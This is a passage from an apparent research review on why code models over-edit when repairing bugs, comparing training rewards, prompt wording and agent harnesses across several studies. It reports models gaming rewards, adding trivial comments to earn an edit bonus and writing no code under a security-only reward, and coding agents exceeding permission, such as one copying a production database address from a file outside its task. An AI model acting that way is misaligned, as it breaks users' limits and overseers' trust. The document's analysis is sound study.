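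The tests largely determine a and b. Hidden tests, which the model can't run before it submits, tend to raise a because an extra check may cover a case that they include. If the model could run the grading tests, it would see the failure and repair only that, so speculative additions would rarely help. Regression tests, which passed before the change and must still pass afterwards, raise b because they catch damage to working code. Hidden tests can also raise b if they check behaviour that the extra edit alters.

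Real training set-ups use tests of both kinds. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), an agent can run the project's existing tests, but its copy of the project omits the tests for the issue. A grader applies the agent's patch to a fresh copy and runs the withheld tests there.

An experiment by Goel and colleagues indicates that an agent can learn little from the tests it can see. They took 2,495 agent patches that had passed their tasks' tests and removed code blocks that neither the agent's own tests nor the project's existing tests required. After this, 10.9% of the patches failed the task tests. An agent that always wrote just enough code to pass the visible tests would therefore lose some reward. That loss isn't an estimate of a, because most of the wrongly removed blocks implemented behaviour that the task needed. When the researchers instead asked models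 to justify each block of their own patches and removed the blocks the models couldn't justify, only 1.8% of the patches broke.

### Training on correctness with and without a size penalty

Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of the reward directly. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to repair programs into which they had planted between one and ten bugs. For each program the model wrote 16 repairs. A repair that failed earned −0.2, and a working repair earned

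reward = 0.1 − excess edit distance

A working minimal fix therefore earned 0.1. A working repair with an excess of 0.3 earned −0.2, the same as a failure, and one with a larger excess earned less.

They then repeated the training with parts of the reward removed or replaced, and tested the model on kinds of bug that did not appear in training. Pass rate here means the share of 400 tasks that the model repaired.

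| Reward | Pass rate | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.284 |
| Edit size and complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.769 |
| Correctness and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 |

The model trained on correctness alone had almost four times the excess of the model trained on both correctness and edit size. This is grade (a) evidence that rewarding a model only for passing tests leaves in place large edits that a size penalty would remove.

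The comparison doesn't show whether correctness-only training made the edits larger, because the paper gives no score for the untrained model on the same bugs. It does give an untrained score of 0.089, but for a version of the experiment with exactly one bug in every program, which generally produces smaller edits. The model trained with the full reward scored 0.024 in that version and 0.050 in the main one, so comparing 0.089 with the correctness-only model's 0.189 in the main version would exaggerate any increase.

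Another result in the same paper allows a rough estimate of the missing score. Zhu and colleagues also trained the model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. With the smallest possible add-on and the full reward, including the size penalty, the excess was 0.166. The penalty probably lowered the excess even with such a small add-on. If so, the untrained model scored at least 0.166 on these bugs, and correctness-only training raised the excess by about 0.02 at most, if at all.

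Large edits also don't seem to have helped on these tasks. The model that made the smallest edits passed 78.2% of them, and the one trained on correctness alone passed 73.5%. The gap is about 19 tasks out of 400, so part of it could be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues attribute the size-only reward's strong result to how they built the data, since a correct repair of a planted bug is also very small.

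Finished models behave similarly. When Zhu and colleagues asked 50 model settings to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points. If that gain came from dropping extra edits, then those edits broke more repairs than they rescued, and a test-based reward on tasks like these would favour smaller edits. The instruction may also have helped in other ways, such as by making models look harder for the bug.

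### Measuring models before and after training

Ke and colleagues tested the same models before training, after training on correctness alone, and after training on an edit-aware reward that also penalises large changes. The experiment on Qwen3-4B lacks this comparison. They used Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, with separate runs for Python and Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits.

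The researchers made the training data by prompting a model to plant bugs in correct solutions, producing 10,242 buggy Python programs and 11,200 in Verilog. The correctness-only and edit-aware runs used the same data, number of steps and settings, so only the reward differed. The researchers then tested the models on 164 Python functions with bugs inserted by people and 352 Verilog programs with bugs inserted by a language model.

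The first figure in each table cell is the share of answers that passed the tests. The figure in brackets is the share that passed and changed no more lines than the reference fix.

| Language and model size | Untrained | Trained on correctness only | Trained on edit-aware reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, 3 billion | 53.8% (33.7%) | 80.5% (34.3%) | 79.1% (68.0%) |
| Python, 7 billion | 86.3% (60.7%) | 89.8% (47.4%) | 91.2% (81.6%) |
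| Verilog, 3 billion | 45.9% (34.1%) | 47.9% (18.6%) | 52.6% (37.4%) |
| Verilog, 7 billion | 57.4% (36.7%) | 68.4% (8.5%) | 68.7% (68.1%) |

Correctness-only training raised the pass rate in every reported case and made minimal repairs rarer among the working ones. The share of working repairs that were as small as the reference fix fell most for the 7-billion-parameter model on Verilog, from about 64% to about 12%.

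In three of the four rows, the share of all answers that were both correct and minimal fell, so the trained models stopped making some minimal repairs that they used to make. Solving harder bugs, which may need larger edits, would not explain this drop, because the models should still have made minimal repairs to the easier bugs. The exception is the smaller model on Python, whose minimal repairs held steady while its pass rate rose by 27 points. Almost all of that gain came from repairs larger than the reference.

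The 7-billion-parameter model was also less likely to produce a minimal working repair in ten attempts after correctness-only training. It produced at least one for 74.2% of the Python bugs before training and 49.1% after it. On Verilog, the figure fell from 54.3% to 10.2%.

Decoding speed measurements give separate evidence of the same change. Ke and colleagues used a technique that proposes the next few tokens by copying them from the buggy code, then accepts those that match what the model would have written. The acceptance rate shows how closely the output follows the original. After correctness-only training, it fell from 49.8% to 26.0% on Verilog and from 57.7% to 47.9% on Python.

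The tendency to make broad changes carried over to a language that was not in the training data. Ke and colleagues trained a model on Python and tested it on Verilog. Correctness-only training cut the share of minimal working repairs from 36.4% to 10.9% and the pass rate from 57.1% to 48.8%. Large rewrites may earn more reward on the training tasks but fail more often on others.

In one case from the paper, a function should round a number to the nearest whole number, with halves going away from zero, so that −14.5 becomes −15. The buggy version has two calls the wrong way round, and swapping them fixes it. The model trained on correctness alone instead replaced the function with a shorter one that rounds −14.5 to −14 and drops the handling of empty input. The model trained with the edit-aware reward changed only the two faulty lines.

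This experiment is grade (a) evidence that training on correctness alone can push models towards larger edits, but its setting may have favoured rewriting. Every request fully described the problem and asked the model to fix the code to solve it. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the programs were short enough to rewrite from the description.

### How the push works inside training

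Ke and colleagues used a method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which compares each attempt with other attempts at the same bug. Its formula explains how edit size can change even though the reward never mentions it. The model writes eight repairs, and each one receives a score, called an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes repairs with a positive advantage more likely and repairs with a negative advantage less likely.

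Suppose, as an invented example, that four of the eight repairs are small and two of those pass, while the other four are large and three of those pass. Each of the five working repairs, whether small or large, gets an advantage of about +0.77, and each failure gets about −1.29. The advantages add up to about +1.03 for the large repairs and −1.03 for the small ones, so training shifts the model towards large repairs. If small and large repairs passed equally often, the totals would be equal and this shift would not occur.

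If all eight repairs pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group about edit size. The edit-aware reward fills this gap. A failed repair still earns 0, but a working one earns

reward = 1 − β × penalty

The penalty lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for edits that are large compared with the other working repairs of the same bug. It applies only when enough attempts pass, so that the model doesn't learn to avoid necessary changes before it can fix the bug.

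On Python, the best setting for the larger model used a β of 0.05 and required 80% of the attempts to pass. A working repair could lose at most 5% of its reward, yet the share of answers that passed with a minimal edit rose from 47.4% under correctness-only training to 81.6%. The small penalty has a large effect because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group. When every repair passes, the penalty is the only difference between their rewards, and the division magnifies it. Raising β to 0.25 lowered the share of answers that passed to 88.8% and the share that passed with a minimal edit to 77.9%.

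### Why the experiments disagree

Correctness-only training sharply increased rewriting in Ke and colleagues' experiment but probably had little effect in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. As described earlier, Zhan and colleagues found larger edits on the training tasks but not on unseen ones.

The type of bug could explain part of the difference. Ke and colleagues' prompt asked for bugs that were "not obvious" and hard to detect. Zhu and colleagues made mechanical changes, such as swapping a call to `min` for one to `max`. If a bug is hard to find, rewriting the function is a more promising way to pass the tests, so a is larger. Ke and colleagues similarly suggest that the model makes large changes to "hit" a correct solution without locating the error. Neither group varied how hard the bugs were to find while holding everything else fixed, so this explanation is grade (d).

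The model's initial pass rate doesn't explain the pattern by itself. The formula predicts a stronger push where p is low, but the smaller model on Python and the larger one on Verilog both passed just over half the time before training. After training, the share of working repairs that were minimal had fallen by about 20 percentage points for the Python model and about 52 for the Verilog one. Either a and b differed between these cases, or something outside the formula was involved.

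Edits may also grow through drift, which the formula doesn't cover. Zhan and colleagues saw edits grow after the pass rate had levelled off, when larger edits no longer seemed to raise it. If the reward neither favours nor penalises larger edits, their size may change as training alters other aspects of the model. Repeating the training several times would help to distinguish drift from a push towards larger edits, since drift should sometimes make edits smaller.

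### Do better solvers leave more unneeded code?

If training on tests pushed models towards large edits, the models that solve the most tasks might also leave the most unneeded code. Goel and colleagues looked for this pattern among the models they ran in GitHub's Copilot CLI, using the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (the same order). On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation between resolve rate and necessity precision was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.69). On DeepSWE, it was −0.59 (p = 0.01), so models that solved more of these longer tasks tended to leave a larger share of unneeded code. Adjusting for which tasks each model had solved weakened the correlation only slightly, to −0.52 (p = 0.03).

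If test-based rewards favoured broad changes, we would expect the DeepSWE result, but it is only grade (c) evidence. A high resolve rate can come from a larger model or better data as well as from more test-based training. The correlation is based on 17 models from four providers, and models from the same provider probably share much of their training.

Extra code could also raise the resolve rate. A model that habitually covers more cases may pass more hidden tests, even though many of its additions are unnecessary in any particular patch. In the formula, *a* would be high on these tasks. DeepSWE's new features can also reasonably include code that the tests never check, and Goel and colleagues treat their count of unneeded code for DeepSWE as an upper limit.

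The lack of correlation on SWE-bench Verified doesn't rule out that test-based rewards favour broad changes either. Goel and colleagues graded only patches that solved the task, so if large edits made a model fail more often, those failures would lower its resolve rate but would not count towards its necessity score. Possible contamination of the benchmark, discussed earlier, could also hide a link.

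### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 look like a natural experiment because they share a pretrained model, but R1 received much heavier reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In Zhu and colleagues' test, R1 had a higher excess edit distance than V3 (0.232 against 0.201) and repaired slightly more of the functions (82.0% against 80.0%).

R1 and V3 differ in more than the reward. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and DeepSeek trained it on different examples. V3 also had its own instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, so it isn't an untrained baseline.

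Other measurements from the same study undermine the idea that R1's training made it rewrite more. When asked to preserve the original code, R1 and V3 both scored 0.171, so the gap disappeared. Under the plain request, R1's repairs also added less cognitive complexity than V3's, 0.67 against 0.80. Zhu and colleagues tested the later V3.1 and V3.2 with reasoning on and off, and both models had marginally lower excess with reasoning on.

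DeepSeek's non-reasoning models rewrote more with each release, from 0.201 for V3 to 0.235 for V3.1 and 0.275 for V3.2. Anthropic's models made smaller edits over successive releases, as described earlier. Both companies may well have used more reinforcement learning on code over this period, though neither publishes enough detail to check. If they did, the opposite trends would suggest that other parts of the reward or training matter more than the presence of tests.

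### Other qualities that tests do not score

Few studies outside work on over-editing measure code size before and after reinforcement learning on tests, and the closest ones measure something slightly different. *ReCode* (2025) trained models to use updated programming interfaces, and their answers grew from about 300 to about 400 tokens during training. That count includes the reasoning text, so the code itself may not have grown. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) found that answer length changed with the choice of reward, and that some mixtures of rewards produced much longer answers without making them more accurate. The models in that study were not editing existing code.

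Ordinary tests don't measure running speed either, and like edit size, it turns out worse when the reward ignores it than when the reward includes it. *RLPF* (2026) compared two models with the same starting point, data and training method but different rewards. Of the correct programs from the model trained on correctness alone, 36.6% failed to run faster than a baseline, compared with 15.0% for the model whose reward included speed. This comparison also doesn't show that correctness-only training made the programs slower.

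Whether a reward pushes models to write more or less code depends on what it leaves out. Kadam describes training in which the reward came only from a security check, and the models learned to write no code, since an empty answer contains no vulnerabilities. Tests rule out empty answers, but they don't limit how much code a model writes.

Models can learn to add edits when rewarded for them. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model that proposes changes inside a code editor. Its developers tried adding a bonus of 0.05 to 0.1 for answers with several separate edits and a penalty of 0.03 for answers with only one. The number of edits per answer rose only from 1.33 to 1.41, but quality fell because the model learned to earn the bonus with meaningless additions such as trivial comments. The developers concluded that they should drop the bonus.

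Reinforcement learning with the study's usual reward, which includes a quality grade from a language model, improved test results and kept the number of edits about the same. So reinforcement learning on code doesn't always lead to more edits. But this is grade (b) evidence, because the reward did not rely on tests alone and the number of edits is a poor measure of their size.

Some developers now include edit size or code quality in the reward. *BoostAPR* (2026), a method for training models to repair programs, rewards a patch for applying cleanly and for the share of tests it passes, and subtracts a penalty that grows with the size of the diff up to a fixed limit. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) describes a method that keeps the tests but also has an agent inspect the project and rank the attempts by quality, then moves credit from lower-ranked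 attempts to higher-ranked ones. The researchers used it in training MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a Xiaomi model with about a trillion parameters. Large coding models therefore don't all learn from tests alone, and over-editing in a model trained this way would need a different or more complicated explanation.

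## Do unclear requests or the tools around the model cause it?

Unclear requests explain part of over-editing, while the tools around the model seem to explain little of it. On short functions, adding one clause that asks the model to keep the original code removes about a third of the excess. But given the same plain request, some models rewrite about seven times as much as others, so the wording can't explain the differences between them. Switching current coding agents to another harness barely changes how much unneeded code the patch contains.

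### What the plain request asks for

The request that Zhu and colleagues sent with each buggy function could be read as asking for more than a repair. It describes the code as what the user has "written so far" and ends with "Fix and complete my function." The system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message, also tells the model to work out the function's requirements from its docstring, the description at the top.

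"Complete" and "written so far" both imply that the function is unfinished, but every function in the benchmark was finished until the researchers added one or two bugs. Pointing the model to the docstring may also encourage it to add behavior the description seems to call for, such as raising an error for bad input. A human programmer with only this message to go on might do the same.

Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of asking for restraint, but both versions of their request included the word "complete", so they did not measure how much that word encourages additions. One more run with a request such as "Fix the bug in my function" would measure this.

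### Adding one clause

The second version of the request adds "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the end of the same sentence. The system prompt, specification, buggy code and tests stay the same, so this is a grade (a) experiment on the wording of the request.

Across the 50 model settings, the mean excess edit distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131. In a typical function of about 100 tokens, that is a drop from roughly 20 unnecessary token changes to 13. The excess fell in every one of the 50 settings, and added cognitive complexity fell by 26.6% on average. This selection shows how much the effect varied:

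| Model setting | Excess, plain request | Excess, with the instruction | Pass rate, plain | Pass rate, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.070 | 0.056 | 91.8% | 93.2% |
| Grok 4.3, reasoning | 0.097 | 0.048 | 86.3% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, reasoning | 0.145 | 0.077 | 85.8% | 87.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.232 | 0.171 | 82.0% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 | 0.157 | 80.8% | 83.5% |
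| Qwen3 235B, July 2025 | 0.304 | 0.296 | 71.5% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.327 | 0.285 | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 0.395 | 0.226 | 72.3% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5 High | 0.438 | 0.228 | 71.3% | 78.5% |

The models that over-edited most usually changed the most under the instruction, but the July 2025 version of Qwen3 235B rewrote heavily and hardly responded. Claude Opus 4.7 had little over-editing left to cut. GPT-5.4 responded strongly with reasoning on but weakly with it off, when its repairs became slightly more complex. Reasoning doesn't reliably help a model follow the instruction, though. On tasks that DeepSeek V3.2 solved both with and without reasoning, its edits under the instruction were larger with reasoning on.

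The mean pass rate rose from 81.5% to 83.7% as the edits got smaller. It rose in 40 of the 50 settings and fell in nine, most sharply for Magistral Medium and DeepSeek R1, which each lost about four points. The excess figures cover only repairs that pass, so an instruction could appear to shrink edits by making difficult repairs fail. Because more repairs passed overall, this can't explain much of the drop in excess.

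They also checked that the result wasn't an accident of sampling by having three models answer each version of the request eight times on 100 tasks. The excess fell by between 17% and 31%. For five open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta, the average excess fell from 0.176 to 0.121, and the models passed more tests.

These results support Zhu and colleagues' view that a model given the plain request behaves as if asked for robust code. But about two-thirds of the excess remains when the model is asked directly to preserve the code. Differences between companies also remain. Even with the instruction, no OpenAI setting scored below 0.157, while 24 of the 42 settings from other companies scored lower than that with the plain request. If unclear wording were the whole cause, the instruction should have brought the models much closer together.

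### How explicit the instruction has to be

"As much as possible" is vague, which may cause some of the remaining excess. Zhu and colleagues tried three stricter instructions on one open model, Qwen3-14B.

| Request | Pass rate | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 79.0% | 0.123 | 0.317 |
| Keep as much of the original as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 | 0.249 |
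| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 | 0.130 |
| Change at most three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 | 0.060 |
| Locate the bug first, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 | 0.086 |

The three-line budget removed about four-fifths of the excess. It suits this benchmark unusually well because the known fix never changes more than two lines. A developer with a real bug can't choose the right budget without knowing roughly what the fix is, and too small a budget would rule out a correct repair.

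Asking the model to locate the bug first is easier to apply. Zhu and colleagues describe this instruction as concerning the order of work more than the size of the patch, but it cut the excess by more than half and produced the highest pass rate. This suggests that models sometimes rewrite a function because they start writing before they have found the error. Ke and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the rewriting that followed training on correctness alone. The evidence is thin because the experiment with this instruction used one model, and the highest and lowest pass rates differ by only about nine tasks out of 400.

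In other function-level experiments, the wording of the prompt mattered, but by different amounts. Chai and colleagues' instruction to edit minimally raised precision for every model they tested with and without it, while Zhong and colleagues' stricter prompt barely changed Olmo3 7B's edits. That model may be too weak to follow such an instruction while solving the problem.

### Why the instruction seems to fail in large codebases

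Luo and colleagues found little benefit from instructions to keep changes small on SWE-bench Verified. They read the papers, reports and code of the 28 repair systems they studied and sorted the systems by whether their prompts explicitly ask for small changes, only imply it, or don't mention size. The percentages show how much larger the systems' successful patches were than the developers' patches.

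| Instruction about patch size | Extra lines changed | Extra net growth in code |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | +208.83% | +168.05% |
| Implied | +49.65% | +9.56% |
| None | +191.39% | +194.09% |

Systems with an explicit instruction changed about as many lines as systems without one. Luo and colleagues conclude that how a system produces its repair matters much more than the wording of its prompt.

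The comparison is only grade (c) evidence, so it can't fully support that conclusion. Zhu and colleagues sent the same model two versions of one request, while Luo and colleagues compared different systems, each with its own model, tools and working method. Developers may also be more likely to add an explicit instruction after noticing that their system writes bloated patches, in which case a useful instruction would still appear alongside large patches. Luo and colleagues describe their analysis as showing association, not causation.

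The measure may also hide an effect of instructions to keep fixes small, because the line counts include test files. An agent can follow such an instruction and still add a long test. Outside test files, the agents in Goel and colleagues' study changed only slightly more lines than developers did, so there was much less excess for an instruction to prevent than there is in edits to short functions.

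The length of an agent's session could also matter. In the function-level benchmark, the preservation instruction comes almost at the end of the prompt. In a large codebase, many pages of source files and test output can come between the instruction and the edit, which may weaken the instruction's influence. This is plausible, but neither study tested it (grade (d)).

A more direct experiment in the same paper suggests that prompts can shrink repository patches, but with a drawback. Luo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the issue, the relevant code and a finished patch from one of four systems, and prompted it to write a more concise patch.

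| System that wrote the patch | Extra lines before | Extra lines after | Issues resolved before | Issues resolved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | +17.62% | +1.02% | 254 | 215 |
| OpenHands | +126.60% | +7.74% | 359 | 330 |
| Moatless | +133.44% | +22.34% | 354 | 310 |
| SWE-agent | +690.91% | +41.70% | 333 | 303 |

The patches became much smaller, but each system lost between 29 and 44 of its resolved issues, or about 8% to 15%. On planted bugs, asking for smaller edits slightly improved the pass rate. The results probably differ because of what the extra code does. Short functions with planted bugs are built so that any change beyond a line or two is unnecessary. In a real patch, a line that looks optional may implement behaviour that the hidden tests check, and the model that rewrote the patch had less chance to discover this than the agent that wrote it.

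Because this experiment edits a finished patch, it doesn't show what would happen if the agent had the instruction from the start. Goel and colleagues planned to test that, and preregistered a prediction that a preservation prompt would cut the unneeded code written during the fix by at least 20% and the unneeded code written during debugging by less than 10%. They did not run the experiment after finding that little unneeded code came from debugging, so the effect of one added clause on the same agent in the same repository is still unknown.

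### Asking agents to justify their changes

If an agent over-edits only because it has misunderstood the request, it should find the unneeded changes when asked to check its patch against the request. The audit mentioned earlier comes close to testing this. Goel and colleagues gave each model the issue and a finished patch that it or a closely related model had written, then had it justify each block or drop it.

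The models dropped 1,238 of 13,729 code blocks. By Goel and colleagues' stricter check, about two-thirds of the dropped blocks were unneeded, so the models chose far better than chance. But the models dropped only 35.5% of all the unneeded blocks. The most informative cases are blocks that changed behaviour the developer had left alone and could be removed with the tests still passing. The models dropped 40.5% of these and gave reasons for keeping the rest.

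A misunderstood request therefore doesn't explain most of the unneeded code in agents' patches. When asked whether each change was required to resolve the issue, the models still kept most of the changes that weren't. This is grade (b) evidence because the models were reviewing finished patches, not writing them. A model can also give a plausible reason for almost any input check, so the audit may measure how easily a model can defend a change more than whether it would have made the change under a clearer request.

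### Stating what an agent may do

Requests can also be unclear about which actions an agent may take. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, 2026) studies agents that exceed their permission while doing harmless tasks. Its benchmark has 500 scenarios, each in two versions that differ only in whether the prompt contains a consent declaration, which spells out what the agent may do.

Claude Code took out-of-scope actions in 17.1% of a set of paired scenarios without the declaration and in none with it. The reported significance level implies that only about a dozen of roughly 70 to 80 scenarios changed, so the exact percentage is uncertain. In the wider study of four agent products and six underlying models, removing the declaration raised the rate of out-of-scope actions by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points on every model that the products shared.

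These actions differ from over-editing. *SNARE* (2026), a later study of the same behaviour, restates Qu's definition of an overeager action as one that the prompt didn't authorise and that either changes files or reads a file marked as sensitive. In one run described in *SNARE*, Claude Code opened a settings file outside its task and copied the address of a production database into a script. Under Qu's definition, changing one line in a forbidden file would be overeager, but rewriting sixty lines of the function the agent was asked to fix would not.

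Qu's experiment is grade (b) evidence for the role of the request, since it changes the wording directly but measures a related behaviour. In Qu's interpretation, an agent that sees the permitted scope written out stops working out the boundaries for itself and matches its actions to the text. A preservation instruction might work in the same way, in which case the model would make a smaller edit when told to without becoming better at judging how much change a task needs.

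### Does the answer format enlarge edits?

The harness determines the format in which a model returns its changes. In Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, the model returns the whole function in a Python code block. Coding agents more often use a diff or search-and-replace, in which the model writes the old text and its replacement.

The edit format affects how much more a model must write to make a larger change. Suppose a 100-line function needs a one-line fix. If the model must return the whole function, it writes about 100 lines whether it changes one of them or all of them. With search-and-replace, the minimal fix takes two lines, the old one and the new one, while replacing the whole function takes about 200. A model with any tendency to keep its answers short would then have a reason to make the smaller edit.

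Search-and-replace also limits the copying mistakes discussed earlier, because text that the model never reprints can't change. The old text has to match the file exactly, so a mistake in copying it usually makes the edit fail, and the model has to try again.

The format could explain part of the difference between the function-level and repository-level results, because the agents in Goel and colleagues' study mostly edited with replacement and patch tools. But the settings also differ in the other ways described earlier, so this is only grade (c) evidence.

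Luo and colleagues roughly compared edit formats within one benchmark. Systems that used structured formats, such as search-and-replace blocks, changed 130.29% more lines than developers, while those that used ordinary diffs changed 227.31% more. This difference could be due to chance. The difference in net growth was statistically significant, but the two groups overlapped almost completely, with an effect size of 0.03 on a scale where 1 would mean no overlap. The systems also differ in many other ways, and the comparison does not isolate models that have to reprint whole files, which is the case that matters most for the hypothesis. It therefore provides little evidence about whether reprinting causes over-editing.

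Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that reprinting is at most a contributing factor. Every model in their test had to return the whole function, yet the excess ranged from 0.060 to 0.438. The preservation instruction also nearly halved GPT-5.5's excess while the format stayed the same. Copying mistakes wouldn't produce JSON parsing or plot legends, which a model has to compose, though the format may make such additions easier.

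Researchers could run a simple controlled test by giving the same models the same 400 functions, asking for a whole function in one run and a search-and-replace edit in another, and comparing the excess changes. They would have to count edits that fail to apply, because a format that models handle badly could lower the pass rate and leave only the easy repairs to compare.

### Do the agent's working steps add the surplus?

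Besides setting the edit format, a harness can let the model explore, run code and revise its work. In Luo and colleagues' study, systems that repeatedly revised a candidate patch changed 406.46% more lines than developers did, compared with 95.60% more for systems that did not. Patch size was also associated with how a system showed code to the model. Systems that supplied whole units of code, such as functions or classes, changed 72.93% more lines than developers, while those that showed a fixed window of lines changed 300.34% more.

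If repeated revision created unneeded code, the steps in which agents revise should contain a lot of it. Goel and colleagues traced each code block to the step in which the agent last wrote it, so we can check this. The table covers the blocks on SWE-bench Verified.

| What the agent was doing | Unneeded blocks | Share of blocks from such steps that were unneeded |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the fix | 3,315 | 25% |
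| Revising the fix | 438 | 29% |
| Testing a hypothesis | 120 | 40% |
| Reproducing the bug | 33 | 30% |
| Reverting earlier changes | 79 | 53% |

Most of the unneeded blocks come from writing the fix, and another 11% come from revising it. Revised code is only slightly more likely to be unneeded than code from the first attempt. Code from debugging is more likely to be unneeded than code from the fix, but there is very little of it, and its unneeded blocks appear in only 55 of the 6,728 patches. Results for DeepSWE were similar, with 72% of the unneeded blocks coming from writing the fix and 22% from revising it.

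These shares depend on how a language model labelled each step. A second model agreed with 84.4% of the labels, and no person checked them. The most common disagreement was over steps that the first model labelled as reproducing the bug and the second labelled as writing the fix. Using the second model's labels for those steps would make the debugging share even smaller. If revising the fix counted as debugging, the debugging share would rise from 3.9% to 14.8%, just under the 15% threshold that Goel and colleagues had registered.

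They also tested whether agents make a patch worse by continuing to edit after they have succeeded. In 4,860 sessions, all of the agent's own tests passed at some point, and in 62% of those the agent kept editing. Cutting the sessions off when the tests first passed reduced the number of code blocks by only 2%, from 7,419 to 7,269, and raised necessity precision only from 0.700 to 0.710, so most of the surplus was already there by then. The later edits that changed the final patch mostly touched tests, documentation or settings.

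This could reconcile the two studies. Iterative systems may write longer patches largely because they add more tests and supporting files, which Luo and colleagues include in their line counts. That would also fit their finding that systems near the top of the leaderboard write larger patches than those near the bottom, since a more thorough agent may well test more. But Goel and colleagues studied only one harness in this much detail, so other ways of revising a patch could still add unneeded code.

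### The same models in different harnesses

A direct test of the harness changes the program around the model while keeping the model and the task fixed. Goel and colleagues compared patches from GitHub's Copilot CLI with patches that the same models wrote in other agents, using only tasks that both Copilot CLI and the other agent had resolved. The figures are the necessity precision of the code, so a higher score means less unneeded code.

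| Tasks and models | Other harness | Score in the other harness | Score in Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 5 | Copilot coding agent | 0.903 | 0.910 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 5 | VS Code agent mode | 0.911 | 0.909 |
| SWE-bench Verified, three models | Claude Code | 0.926 | 0.923 |
| DeepSWE, three Claude models | Claude Code | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| DeepSWE, six GPT models | Codex CLI | 0.787 | 0.794 |

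None of these averages changed by more than 0.007. The largest reported change for a single model on SWE-bench Verified was 0.016, when GPT-6 Astra moved to Claude Code. By comparison, the 18 models ranged from 0.765 to 0.946 when they all worked in Copilot CLI. They had the same tools there, so the tools can't explain that gap. Within this group of agents, the choice of model matters far more than the choice of harness.

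The comparison covers a narrow range of harnesses. All five are mature products that let a model read files, run commands and make targeted edits, and three come from GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft. A harness that required complete files, or gave the model no way to run tests, might produce different results. The comparison also includes only tasks that both harnesses solved, so it leaves out cases where a harness made the model fail. The measure misses rewrites mixed into the fix, so a harness could change how much code a model rewrites around the bug without changing the score. Within those limits, the result is grade (a) evidence that swapping one current agent for another has little effect on unneeded code.

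### What a change of wording can show

When told to preserve the existing code, even the models that over-edit most can write much smaller working repairs, usually without losing correctness. Over-editing on these tasks is therefore a default that users can influence.

If asking a model to change less code reduces over-editing, that doesn't show what caused the over-editing. Developers train models to follow requests, so the instruction should work whatever the cause. It would work on a model that learned to write whole functions in pretraining, or one whose raters rewarded extra checks or whose tests never penalised them. Its success also doesn't prove that the plain request was unclear, since the model may have understood it and over-edited anyway.

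Testing whether unclear requests cause the extra edits would require a human baseline. Researchers could give experienced programmers the same plain request and buggy functions, then measure the size of their repairs. If the programmers also added input checks and restructured loops, the wording would explain much of the models' extra editing. If they mostly changed one line, the request would be clear enough for a competent reader, and the extra editing would be due to the models. Zhu and colleagues asked developers to compare finished repairs but not to write any.

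## What does training models to edit less reveal about the cause?

Developers can train a small model to make smaller edits with little computation and without reducing the number of bugs it fixes. So the small models in these experiments could already write compact repairs before this training, and they over-edited mostly by default. The experiments reveal much less about which stage of training produced that default, because later training can change it regardless of its origin.

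### Four ways to teach small edits

Zhu and colleagues compared four methods of training Qwen3-4B, the model from their reward experiment. Every method used the same 4,141 programs with planted bugs, taken from DeepCoder, a public set of coding problems, but each taught the model something different:

- Supervised training on minimal fixes taught the model to reproduce the original program with the planted bugs undone.
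- Supervised training on the model's own repairs started with eight attempts per program. The researchers trained the model on the three working attempts closest to the minimal fix.
- Preference optimisation used the same eight attempts and taught the model to prefer the working repair with the smallest edit over the one with the largest.
- Reinforcement learning used the reward described earlier, which gives a small bonus for passing and subtracts the excess edit distance.

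The researchers then tested each model on 400 programs with the 14 types of bug from training, and on 400 with 20 other types, such as swapping `break` for `continue`. They also ran LiveCodeBench, where models write solutions to competition problems from scratch, to see whether the training had damaged general coding ability. The untrained model scored 32.6% on LiveCodeBench.

| Training method | Pass rate, familiar bugs | Pass rate, unseen bugs | Excess edit distance, unseen bugs | Change on LiveCodeBench (points) |
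|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, minimal fixes | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 |
| Supervised, own smallest repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 |
| Preference optimisation | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 |

After supervised training on minimal fixes, the model repaired nearly all of the familiar bugs but fewer than half of the unseen ones. It made very few unnecessary changes on the unseen bugs, but that measurement covers only the successful repairs. The model seems to have learned to reverse a particular set of changes. Its LiveCodeBench score also fell by nearly half.

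The drop is more striking because the two lists of bugs overlap. Both include swapping `min` for `max` and off-by-one errors in `range` calls. The overlap also makes the other three methods' good results weaker evidence of generalisation than "unseen" suggests.

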